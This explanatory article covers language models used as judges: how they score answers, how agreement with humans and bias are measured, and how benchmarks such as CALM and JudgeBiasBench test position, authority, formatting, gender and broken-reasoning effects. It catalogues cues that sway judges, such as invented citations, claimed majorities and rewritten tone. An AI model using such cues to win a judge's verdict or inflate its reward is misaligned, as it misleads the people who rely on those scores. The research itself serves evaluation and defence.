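# Biases of language models used as judges: missed falsehoods, gender, authority and formatting, and how they are exploited

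## How language models and people judge answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores an answer or picks the best of several. Developers use LLM judges to compare AI systems, grade tests and supply the reward when they train new models. Until about 2023, people did most of this work. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and their verdicts are often close to those of human raters. But they sometimes miss plain falsehoods, and their verdicts can change because of features unrelated to the quality of an answer, such as an invented citation, a note on the author's gender or a set of bold headings.

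### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can grade some answers without a judge, by comparing a multiple-choice letter with a key or running code against tests. A travel essay or a piece of medical advice has no key, because many different texts would be equally good. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so they measure quality poorly when a good answer may share almost none of that wording.

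Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that users strongly preferred early chatbots trained to follow instructions, but that this training barely changed scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The raw model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, and Alpaca-13B, the same model after instruction training, scored 48.1. The difference was much larger when GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded their replies to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Alpaca-13B scored 4.53.

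People can judge answers instead of models, but expert judgment takes a lot of time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared pieces of professional work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results use nine comparisons per task and model across 220 tasks, so judging each model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a working year. Votes from the public are easier to collect. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues set up, visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site received about 30,000 votes within a month, but these reflect the visitors' own tastes and the questions they chose to ask.

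Zheng and colleagues proposed using GPT-4 in place of both kinds of rater. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions in eight categories including writing and mathematics, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists two more systems from 2023 that applied the same idea. In G-Eval, GPT-4 filled in evaluation forms with explicit criteria, and AlpacaFarm was a framework for collecting and simulating human preferences.

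### One judgment, step by step

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to one question and decides which is better. The comparison uses a single prompt, and the one from MT-Bench is still typical.

The judging prompt first tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order, length and names of the answers. It then gives the user's question, for example whether bread lasts longer in the fridge, and two answers under neutral labels. Answer A explains that the cold slows mould but makes bread go stale sooner, so it is better to freeze whatever will not be eaten within a few days. Answer B recommends the fridge, claiming that it keeps bread soft for two weeks.

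The judge then writes a short explanation, for instance that A is right about staling and that B would leave the user with dry bread. Finally, it gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read and count, with one letter each for A, B and a tie.

In this basic procedure, the model doesn't look anything up. It produces the explanation and the verdict as it produces any other text, from the prompt and from what it learned in training. Because the prompt includes the answers being judged, their order can affect the verdict, so many evaluators run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This precaution mattered a great deal in 2023, when GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in only 65% of cases on pairs of very similar answers. Order hardly affects the LLM judges of 2026, according to tests of five of them in *Cheap,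 Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026).

### Scores, reference answers and reward models

Comparing every answer with every other takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. In single-answer scoring, the judge instead sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. This is much faster in training, where a model writes several answers to each question and the judge has to rate them all. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a scoring judge on the same hardware.

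Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge scoring answers one at a time may miss small differences between them, and that scores are likely to change more than comparisons when someone replaces the judge model. Some tasks still need a score. A teacher deciding whether a proof deserves four points or six learns little from knowing that it is better than another proof. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback and rubric-based grading among the main uses of single-answer scoring. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judge scores each one separately or uses them all to reach one score.

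Either format can include a reference answer. This can help even when the judge is able to solve the problem itself, as an example from the MT-Bench paper shows. A customer buys five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45, which makes 280 dollars. GPT-4 got this right when asked to solve the problem. When asked to judge two wrong answers, 115 and 295, it added 100 + 90 + 90, got 295 and declared the second answer correct. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, and then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced it to 3. The sample is very small, but newer and larger tests had similar results. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models that scored single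 answers matched human preferences 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one.

A reward model judges answers without writing anything. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number R(q, a) for an answer a to a question q, and train it on pairs in which people, or another model, have marked the better answer. The usual training objective widens the margin R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) by which the preferred answer a⁺ outscores the rejected answer a⁻. As *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, a reward model's unwritten criteria come from its training data, and it usually gives no explanation that a reader could check. If the people who labelled the pairs favoured bullet points, the model can learn to favour them too.

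A newer type, the typed decision model, falls between the two. It returns a probability for each permitted answer ("A" or "B", for example) and no text. Lukassen and colleagues found that the LLM judges of 2026 cost a median of 37 times as much per judgment as typed decision models. At the lower price, automatic judging and its flaws could become far more common.

### Where LLM judges work in 2026

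Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one of the best-known rankings of language models. Five of the nine tests in its main index use an LLM judge for at least part of the score, and those five carry 60% of the weight. In one test, the judge only checks whether an answer matches the key. In another, it marks answers about long PDF documents criterion by criterion, without seeing the documents. In a third, it compares two business deliverables, once for the depth of the analysis and once for how professional they look. Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of GDPval, in which a panel of three LLMs replaces the human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues had also built an automated grader for GDPval, but they did not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

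In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever scores well. The developers of the model described in *Thomson* (2026) use programmatic checks wherever they can verify an outcome, such as whether the model used a tool correctly, and leave qualities such as a report's style and completeness to LLM judges. Even a very small judge can steer training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised a model's score on a science rubric from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a text-writing judge more than four times as large brought the score to 0.594 and took over ten times as much judging time.

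LLM judges also check content before or after it reaches users. Medicine has adopted them quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest group concerned support for clinical decisions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLMs rated how safely chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis. Their majority vote matched the human consensus almost perfectly on one criterion and only weakly on another.

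Language models are also used to review research. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), five LLMs and a human expert assessed published studies against a quality checklist. The same kind of prompt can be used to judge CVs, and a biased verdict in hiring directly harms a person.

### Human raters as the standard

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which judge and human give the same verdict. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to gain acceptance for LLM judges. It leaves out ties and comparisons in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, about a third of the total. When these are included and the changed verdicts are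 counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

How often two humans agree with each other matters as much as how often the judge agrees with them. If two experts disagree in three cases out of ten, no judge can agree with each of them in nine out of ten. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore treats the reliability of a single human reviewer as the ceiling for any comparison between judge and human. In GDPval, human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

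A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which models' answers it compares. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% when the models were similar in strength to almost 100% when they were very unequal. A test set with many unequal pairs will therefore make any judge look more reliable than it is.

Raw agreement also includes luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all A-or-B questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

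κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If a judge and a human both choose A half the time and agree on 80 of 100 pairs, then Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

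Kappa makes different tasks easier to compare. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried several judge set-ups on MT-Bench, and the best agreed with people in 71.0% of cases, a kappa of 0.549. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the judge and annotators decided whether a reply broke a given rule, agreement was 86.7% and kappa was 0.71. The raw agreement figures differ partly because Soumik's judges had more options, since they could also declare a tie. Two humans in *EUDAIMONIA* reached a kappa of 0.76, so its judge agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

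When one label is rare, kappa can be close to zero even if a judge and a human agree on most replies. Suppose each flags 5 of 100 replies as harmful, but never the same ones. They agree that 90 replies are harmless, but Pₑ is 0.905, so κ is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a judge whose kappa was 0.85 on a common type of violation and about zero on two rare ones. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of the violations. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a kappa of zero still means that the judge and the humans overlapped no more than chance would produce in picking out the rare cases, which matter most in a safety check.

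None of these measures shows that a verdict is right. Human raters miss errors, get tired and like good-looting text, and a judge that shares their tastes will agree with them for the wrong reasons. Their votes can also change. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, the raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. These figures don't show whether the raters recognised a better argument or were persuaded by a fluent explanation.

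Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked models on tasks with known correct answers, once by accuracy and once by pairwise comparisons. The two rankings agreed strongly, so a preference for style had not outweighed correctness. But a ranking averages over many verdicts, and mistakes that affect all models alike cancel out. They don't cancel out for someone who relies on a single verdict, such as one about a medical reply or an applicant.

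### Judgment bias and judgment error

A wrong verdict can have two quite different causes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, the paper that introduces the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, separate them with a simple model. They write the judge as a function J(I, R, C), where I is the user's task, R the set of answers and C the context of the judgment, such as a remark that most people prefer the second answer. Its output is a score or a ranking. Ideally, that output depends only on how well each answer does the task:

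J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂), …)

Q(I, R₁) stands for the task-related quality of the first answer, and f turns the qualities into a verdict. The context C has dropped out on the right-hand side. In real judges it comes back, together with task-irrelevant attributes Z₁, Z₂ and so on, such as the tone, length or layout of each answer:

J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂), …, Z₁, Z₂, …, C)

Judgment bias is a systematic change in verdicts caused by a change in Z or C while every Q stays the same. Judgment error is a wrong estimate of Q that occurs because the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the answer. Zhou and colleagues illustrate error with a reply containing the claim that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers this reply has failed at arithmetic rather than been influenced by an irrelevant cue.

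In the bread example, suppose someone adds a made-up baking handbook as a source for answer B, and the judge switches from A to B. This is bias, because the added source doesn't make B any truer. If the judge had picked B from the start because it had never learned how bread goes stale, that would be error. More knowledge would correct the error but might not reduce the bias.

Error and bias are not always easy to separate. GPT-4 could do the bookshop sum, but as a judge it got the sum wrong because the wrong answers it was shown misled it. This would count as error in the model of Zhou and colleagues, although a lack of knowledge hardly explains it. What belongs to Q also depends on the task. Layout is irrelevant to the bread question but matters for a slide deck, and the experts who graded GDPval often considered structure and style.

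Four weaknesses have drawn particular attention. Misinformation oversight is the failure to notice or penalise false statements or faulty reasoning in an answer. Zhou and colleagues class it as an error rather than a bias, but CALM, the older benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues build on, lists a form of it as a bias. A judge shows gender bias when cues about someone's gender change the verdict, and authority bias when a citation, a famous name or a claimed expert source changes it, regardless of the content's quality. Formatting bias, or beauty bias, is a preference for headings, lists, bold type or emojis over the same content in plain prose.

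## How a judge's bias is measured

Researchers measure a judge's bias by changing one feature of an answer or of the prompt, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the verdict changes. The same judge can look unbiased or badly biased depending on which answer has the changed feature.

### A perturbation test, step by step

The test starts with two answers, one labeled as better. Suppose the judge picks A, the better answer in the bread example. The tester then adds the made-up handbook to B, changes nothing else, and asks the judge again. A judge that ignores the handbook will still pick A.

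A switch to B could come from the handbook or from chance. A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Testers therefore use hundreds of pairs, and careful ones also send every original prompt a second time to see how many verdicts change by chance.

Some cues are fixed sentences that fit any pair of answers, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer Assistant B. Others depend on the answer's content, so the tester usually has another language model write them, for example by asking it to rewrite the answer in an angry tone without changing its meaning.

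### Three benchmarks

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which covers twelve biases. Nine concern the answers or the prompt: the order of the answers, their length, the names of famous models, a claimed majority, an irrelevant remark, broken reasoning, citations, emotional tone and notes about identity. The other three concern the judge's own reasoning or writing, for example whether it scores its own answers higher than other models do.

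Ye and colleagues tested six LLM judges from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Most of the tests use one of two collections of answer pairs. The first has about 500 questions from mathematics and science tests. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a clear answer and a muddled one, both reaching the correct result. In one pair, both answers conclude that a pen costs one dollar, but the clear one works it out in two steps while the muddled one includes the phrase "boom, you got the mag price". The second collection has 439 questions from public datasets made for training chatbots, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

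JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, also has twelve bias types, which only partly overlap with CALM's. It adds formatting, flattery, confident wording and needless detail, and leaves out faulty reasoning. For each type, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the better one. For the seven types that concern style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature being tested from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The gender and race tests add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. The remaining three tests change only the order of the answers or the text around them. One of these puts the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers, as if the second corrected the first.

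A rewrite can damage an answer, so Zhou and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the rewritten and prefixed pairs again. They kept a pair only if Gemini still chose the answer people had preferred. This check removed about a third of the 4,500 pairs it was applied to, and the final benchmark has 4,504 instances across all twelve tests. But Gemini is itself a strong LLM judge, so the check also removes pairs where the cue changes Gemini's choice. The benchmark may therefore understate how well the cues work.

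In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests, leaving out the three about the judge's own reasoning and writing. They compared two LLM judges from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return only probabilities. They added three tests, two that put citations or padding on the better answer and one that tries a neutral note. Each judge received 13,251 perturbed prompts once and 972 original prompts twice. The whole run cost between $0.26 and about $3 for a typed decision model, and between $5 and $111 for an LLM judge.

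| | CALM | JudgeBiasBench | Lukassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 | 12 | 12 (9 from CALM, 3 new) |
| Judges | 6 LLM judges | 11 LLM judges, 7 reward models | 7 LLM judges, 8 typed decision models |
| Source of the "better" label | GPT-4-Turbo's instructions, or preference datasets | Human preferences | Same as CALM |
| Better answer shown first | Always, in the released data | Always, in the position test | In half the pairs |
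| Second run of unchanged prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main measure | Robustness rate | Bias sensitivity rate | Excess |

### Robustness, consistency and excess

For each pair i, let yᵢ be the verdict on the original prompt, yᵢ′ the verdict when the tester sends the same prompt again, and ŷᵢ the verdict on the perturbed prompt. With N perturbed prompts, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

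RR = (number of prompts with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N

CR = (number of prompts with yᵢ′ = yᵢ) / N

A robustness rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge repeats its verdicts when nothing changes. In CALM's position test, GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and GPT-4o kept 77.6%. When nothing changed, GPT-4-Turbo repeated 85.6% of its verdicts and GPT-4o repeated 92.5%. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's changes would therefore have happened without the swap, so order affected it less than it affected GPT-4o, even though their robustness rates are similar.

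Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that occur by chance and call the rest the excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Applied to CALM's figures, this gives about 0.04 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.15 for GPT-4o, or 4 and 15 verdicts per 100.

The correction can change how classes of judges compare. Typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, while LLM judges do so more often. The median typed decision model looks more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but is more robust in only three by the excess.

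The excess slightly understates a cue's effect for judges that often change their verdicts by chance. For example, a judge with a consistency rate of 0.90 changes 10 verdicts in 100 pairs by chance. Suppose a cue by itself changes 20. If the two act independently, they both affect the same pair in 2 cases, and with only two possible verdicts, those 2 verdicts change twice and end up where they started. The cue alone then changes 18 verdicts and chance alone changes 8, for a total of 26. Repeating the original prompts changes 10, so the excess is 26 − 10 = 16 per 100, or 0.16, although the cue acted on 20.

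In general, if the cue changes a share q of verdicts and chance changes a share r = 1 − CR, then

1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

E = q(1 − 2r) = q(2CR − 1)

In the example, the excess is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The cue and chance may not act independently, since both tend to affect close calls. If both affect the same pair in a share s of cases, the excess is q − 2s, which is never larger than q. A small bias in an erratic judge can therefore go undetected, but an unbiased judge won't appear biased as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the cue. Dividing the excess by 2CR − 1 could recover q, but Lukassen and colleagues decided against this because it assumes independence and magnifies the noise in the least consistent judges.

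In the test with broken reasoning, the tester ruins the reasoning of the better answer, so the other answer becomes the better one and the verdict should change. Verdicts that stay the same are therefore errors, and the formula for the excess becomes RR + CR − 1.

To check for chance, Lukassen and colleagues shuffled which of a judge's verdicts on an item counted as the repetition and which as perturbed, and compared the actual excess with 10,000 such shuffles. For the typed decision models, the excess was statistically significant in 81 of 88 combinations of model and test. But a significant excess can be too small to matter, because when a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changes is significant. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 per 100, which was true of 43 of the 88 combinations.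 This threshold is a matter of judgment, and a stricter one might be appropriate for a hiring tool.

### Correct verdicts that become wrong

The robustness rate and the excess compare a judge with itself and don't depend on which answer is better. This is an advantage when the labels are unreliable, but it means that a harmful change counts the same as a lucky one. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) of Zhou and colleagues counts only the harm:

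BSR = (verdicts correct before the cue and wrong after it) / (verdicts correct before the cue)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, judged 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly. After the cues were added, 384 of these verdicts became wrong, so its rate is 384 / 3,777, or 10.2%. Because 291 of its 727 wrong verdicts also became right, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points, from 83.9% to 81.8%.

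Some of these 291 corrections probably happened by chance, especially where the judge was uncertain. In other cases, the rewrite may have made the worse answer even worse, for example by adding clumsy praise, or the judge may have been biased against the cue and so chosen the other answer. JudgeBiasBench doesn't include a second run of the original prompts, so its figures can't separate these causes or show how many, if any, of the 384 harmful changes also happened by chance.

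The balance between the two directions is still informative. If the cues had no systematic effect, about as many verdicts should turn wrong as turn right. McNemar's test compares the two counts b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is 92² / 675, or about 12.5. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if harmful and helpful changes were equally likely, so the cues did shift its verdicts towards the worse answer, but only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 harmful changes and only 118 helpful ones. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had 288 harmful changes and 243 helpful ones, a difference that chance could explain, although its bias sensitivity rate of 11.4% is higher than Claude's.

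The rate measures how many good verdicts a cue would spoil. Measuring bias also requires the number of bad verdicts the cue would correct and a consistency rate.

### The cue on either answer

A judge that rewards a cue makes mistakes when the cue is on the worse answer, while one that punishes it makes mistakes when the cue is on the better answer. A test that puts the cue only on worse answers, or only on better ones, can therefore miss a large bias completely.

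Emotional tone shows how large the gap can be. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the worse answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median LLM judge of 2026 was right 99% of the time, slightly more often than before the rewrite. Lukassen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had the emotional tone. If a benchmark had included emotional rewrites of only the worse answer, these judges would have seemed almost immune to tone.

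CALM tests tone on both answers, but it adds padding only to the worse one, and its example of a fake citation is also on the worse one. A judge that distrusts citations would pass such a test and even gain accuracy, because it would be rejecting the worse answer for the wrong reason. Some cues need to be tested on only one answer. A claimed majority or a famous model's name favors the answer it is attached to, so Lukassen and colleagues placed both on the worse answer, where they could mislead the judge.

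JudgeBiasBench has the opposite gap in its gender and race tests, where the identity sentence is always attached to the better answer. Its bias sensitivity rate counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, so it rises when a judge penalises the group. It doesn't detect favouritism towards the group, which turns wrong verdicts into correct ones.

The direction of a bias can also be lost if the formula drops the sign. CALM measures self-preference by dividing the score a model gives its own answers by the score other models give them, then subtracting 1. The first version of the CALM paper (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the absolute value of the result. ChatGPT had scored its own answers lower than the other models did, 5.21 against 5.72, but the paper reported an error of 8.9%, as if ChatGPT had favoured itself. The 2025 version keeps the sign, so ChatGPT's figure is negative.

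### A neutral cue as a control

Suppose adding the note "Assistant A identifies as female" to the end of a prompt changes 5 more verdicts in 100 than chance would. The word "female" may be responsible, but any odd sentence in the same place might have had the same effect. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with a neutral note.

As a control, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the identity in the note with "software engineer". For the typed decision models, this note changed about as many verdicts as notes with the six identities from CALM, so the test detected an effect from adding a note but no further effect from the identity. CALM has no such control, so its robustness rates for identity notes combine the effect of adding a note with any effect of the identity.

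For rewritten answers, the right control would be a paraphrase by the same model that keeps the original tone, not a neutral note. Without that paraphrase, a test of angry answers also measures the effect of whatever else changes when GPT-4-Turbo rewrites a text.

### A balanced order

In CALM's released data, the better answer always comes first. A program that always printed "A" would be 100% accurate on these pairs and would have a perfect robustness rate in every test except the one that swaps the answers. A milder preference for the first answer also inflates a judge's scores, but by less.

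Results from JudgeBiasBench suggest that a preference for the first answer can raise a judge's measured accuracy. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right on 86.4% of the original pairs in the position test, where the better answer comes first. It was right on only 66.4% of the original pairs in the test of whether a claimed majority sways the judge, which uses another 500 pairs from the same source. Its preference for the first answer probably explains the gap, because 45.8% of its correct verdicts in the position test became wrong when the answers changed places.

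A different problem arises when a judge prefers the second answer and the test always shows the better answer first. The judge's first verdicts are then wrong and become right after the swap, and the bias sensitivity rate does not include these verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues avoided both problems without extra work by showing the better answer first in half of the pairs.

### Position bias from 2024 to 2026

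Position bias is the easiest bias to test, because swapping two answers leaves their wording unchanged. It has also changed the most. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the swap changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, and both models favoured the first answer. CALM's figures for the same models are 34 and 15, so two separate runs with different settings gave similar results.

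Among the five LLM judges of 2026, the excess was 1 per 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 6 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. None of them met the paper's condition for a bias, but the confidence interval for Qwen3.8-27B runs from 2 to 10, so that model could still have a moderate position bias.

The decline varied by kind of judge. All eight typed decision models had a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24, although they were instructed to ignore the order. Most are language models with a new output stage, and two use Qwen3.8-27B itself. Lukassen and colleagues could not determine why the bias returns. The cause might be the extra training, the form of the request or the fact that these models write no explanation before they decide.

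The excess leaves out verdict changes that would have occurred without the swap. In one of these comparisons, Clef, a typed decision model based on Qwen3.8-27B, had an excess of 14, more than twice that of its parent model, because Clef's changes came from the order, while many of Qwen's would have occurred anyway. But after the swap, Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts and Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8%, so the two judges are about equally unreliable for someone who relies on a single verdict.

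The problem was worse with more than two answers, at least in 2024. When Ye and colleagues showed judges three or four answers in rotating order, most models kept the same choice in fewer than half of the cases. This is partly because a judge counted as robust only if it made the same choice in every order, and more answers mean more orders.

### Close calls and hidden shifts

The size of a measured bias depends on the pairs of answers as well as on the judge. In most tests of typed decision models, the cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions, and reversed many confident verdicts too.

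A benchmark where most answers are close in quality will therefore make most judges look more biased than one with clear differences. Ye and colleagues suspected this effect in 2024, when the judges they tested were less robust on everyday chatbot questions than on mathematics and science, where the better answer stood out more. Bias figures from different benchmarks are thus not directly comparable, even when the formula is the same.

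A cue can also move a judge without changing its verdict. If the probability of answer B rises from 0.20 to 0.40, A still wins and the robustness rate stays at 1. Lukassen and colleagues measure this as the average change in the probability of the answer that carries the cue:

Δp = average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability before the cue and p̂ᵢ is the probability after it. When the prompt stayed the same, the median model's probabilities moved by only 0.003. With cues such as a claimed majority or a swap, they moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict.

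Reward models show the same effect in their scores. For an older Skywork model, the average margin between the better and the worse answer shrank from 8.23 to 5.76 when Zhou and colleagues added their cues. A shift in scores affects a ranking only if it reverses the order of two answers, but in training every shift changes what the model learns.

### Weak points of the tests

The method assumes that a perturbation doesn't change an answer's quality, which is often doubtful when a model writes the altered version. GPT-4-Turbo was asked to change only the tone, but one of its angry answers begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Many people would call that a worse answer. In CALM's mathematics and science pairs, the two answers differ mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. A judge that changes its verdict may therefore be responding to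 a real drop in quality rather than showing bias.

The pattern of changed verdicts gives some support to this worry. For emotional rewrites, differences between pairs accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every judge, and others changed almost none. Either the pairs where almost every judge changed its verdict are hard for any language model, or their rewrites changed more than the tone. Settling this would require human judgments of the same pairs, which Lukassen and colleagues did not collect.

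Mistakes in the data also make bias harder to measure. In CALM's released file, most of the fake citations are attached to the wrong answers, apparently because they got mixed up after GPT-4-Turbo wrote them, so Lukassen and colleagues had to generate new ones. The labels are also imperfect, since some rejected answers in the chatbot datasets may be as good as the preferred ones. Such labels distort accuracy and the bias sensitivity rate but have little effect on the excess.

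All of CALM's questions and answers are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. A judge trained on a pair could recognise the better answer and resist a cue that would mislead it on new material. Testing judges on new pairs would check for this, and the steep fall in position bias would be more convincing if it also appeared there.

The cues used to test for bias are often unlike those a judge would see in use. A test may state that Assistant A loves pasta, or add a label giving a person's background at the end of the prompt. Real prompts rarely do either, and a person's background usually shows in a name, a dialect or a choice of topic. In one invented quotation, Nelson Mandela comments on a young bird leaving its nest. A judge may be right to reject an answer that cites such a source, and it could react quite differently to a genuine reference.

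## Overlooking false statements and broken reasoning

A judge may prefer a false answer because it lacks the relevant fact, because it has the fact but doesn't check the answer against it, or because it detects the error but still rates the answer higher. These failures produce the same verdict but need different remedies. In the bread example, answer B falsely claims that a fridge keeps bread soft for two weeks. A judge that never learned how bread goes stale has no basis for rejecting the claim. One that did learn it may still fail to check the claim, and one that detects the error may choose B anyway because the rest of the answer seems more helpful.

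### Not knowing, not checking and not minding

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an expensive frontier model that praised a bug in a solution to a task about intervals. When asked to solve the task itself, the model succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its own solutions contained variants of the same misconception about intervals that touch. A smaller, cheaper judge solved the task in all three attempts and was not misled by the faulty solution. Three attempts are few, but the similarity between the bug the model praised and the bugs it wrote is good evidence that it lacked the knowledge to judge the solution correctly.

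A judge's knowledge can also go out of date. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that has not learned the latest guidelines and so prefers the outdated answer.

GPT-4 could do the sum in the bookshop bill, so its mistake was a failure to check. *S2J* (2025) found a similar gap in other models, which had knowledge they didn't use when judging. They solved problems less well while judging than when they only had to solve them.

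A judge can also detect an error but give it too little weight. The prompt that Lukassen and colleagues took from CALM lists accuracy alongside five other qualities, such as level of detail, and gives it no special weight. A judge could follow this prompt, point out that B is wrong about the fridge, and still choose B for its detail. Choosing a response despite an error can be reasonable when the error is minor, such as one wrong date in an excellent essay, but not when it is a wrong dose in a medical reply.

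The evidence on how often judges overlook false statements and broken reasoning is indirect. In health care, Li and colleagues found that judges often confuse surface features with quality and imitate rubric scoring instead of applying the rubric as a rule. When such a judge gives a flawed answer a high score, it may have missed the errors or given them too little weight, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

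Two extra requests can help show why a judge preferred an answer that contains an error. The tester first asks the judge to answer the question itself, then to list the errors in the answer it preferred. A judge that gets the question wrong probably lacks the knowledge. If it gets the question right but lists no errors, it probably didn't check the answer. If it lists the error but keeps its verdict, it gave the error little weight. In the commit-first experiments, twelve attempts at the question cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger one.

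### The broken-reasoning test

CALM tests for what Ye and colleagues call fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final result. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in each of 500 pairs so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed correct. The judge should then switch to the other answer, which is clumsy but sound.

The table gives the results of Lukassen and colleagues. The last column shows how often each judge preferred the clumsy answer before the clear one contained any errors.

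| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100, beyond chance (95% interval) | Clumsy answer already preferred, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 (31 to 40) | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 1 (0 to 2) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 (7 to 13) | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 (4 to 9) | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 (3 to 7) | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 (2 to 7) | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 (1 to 4) | 2 |

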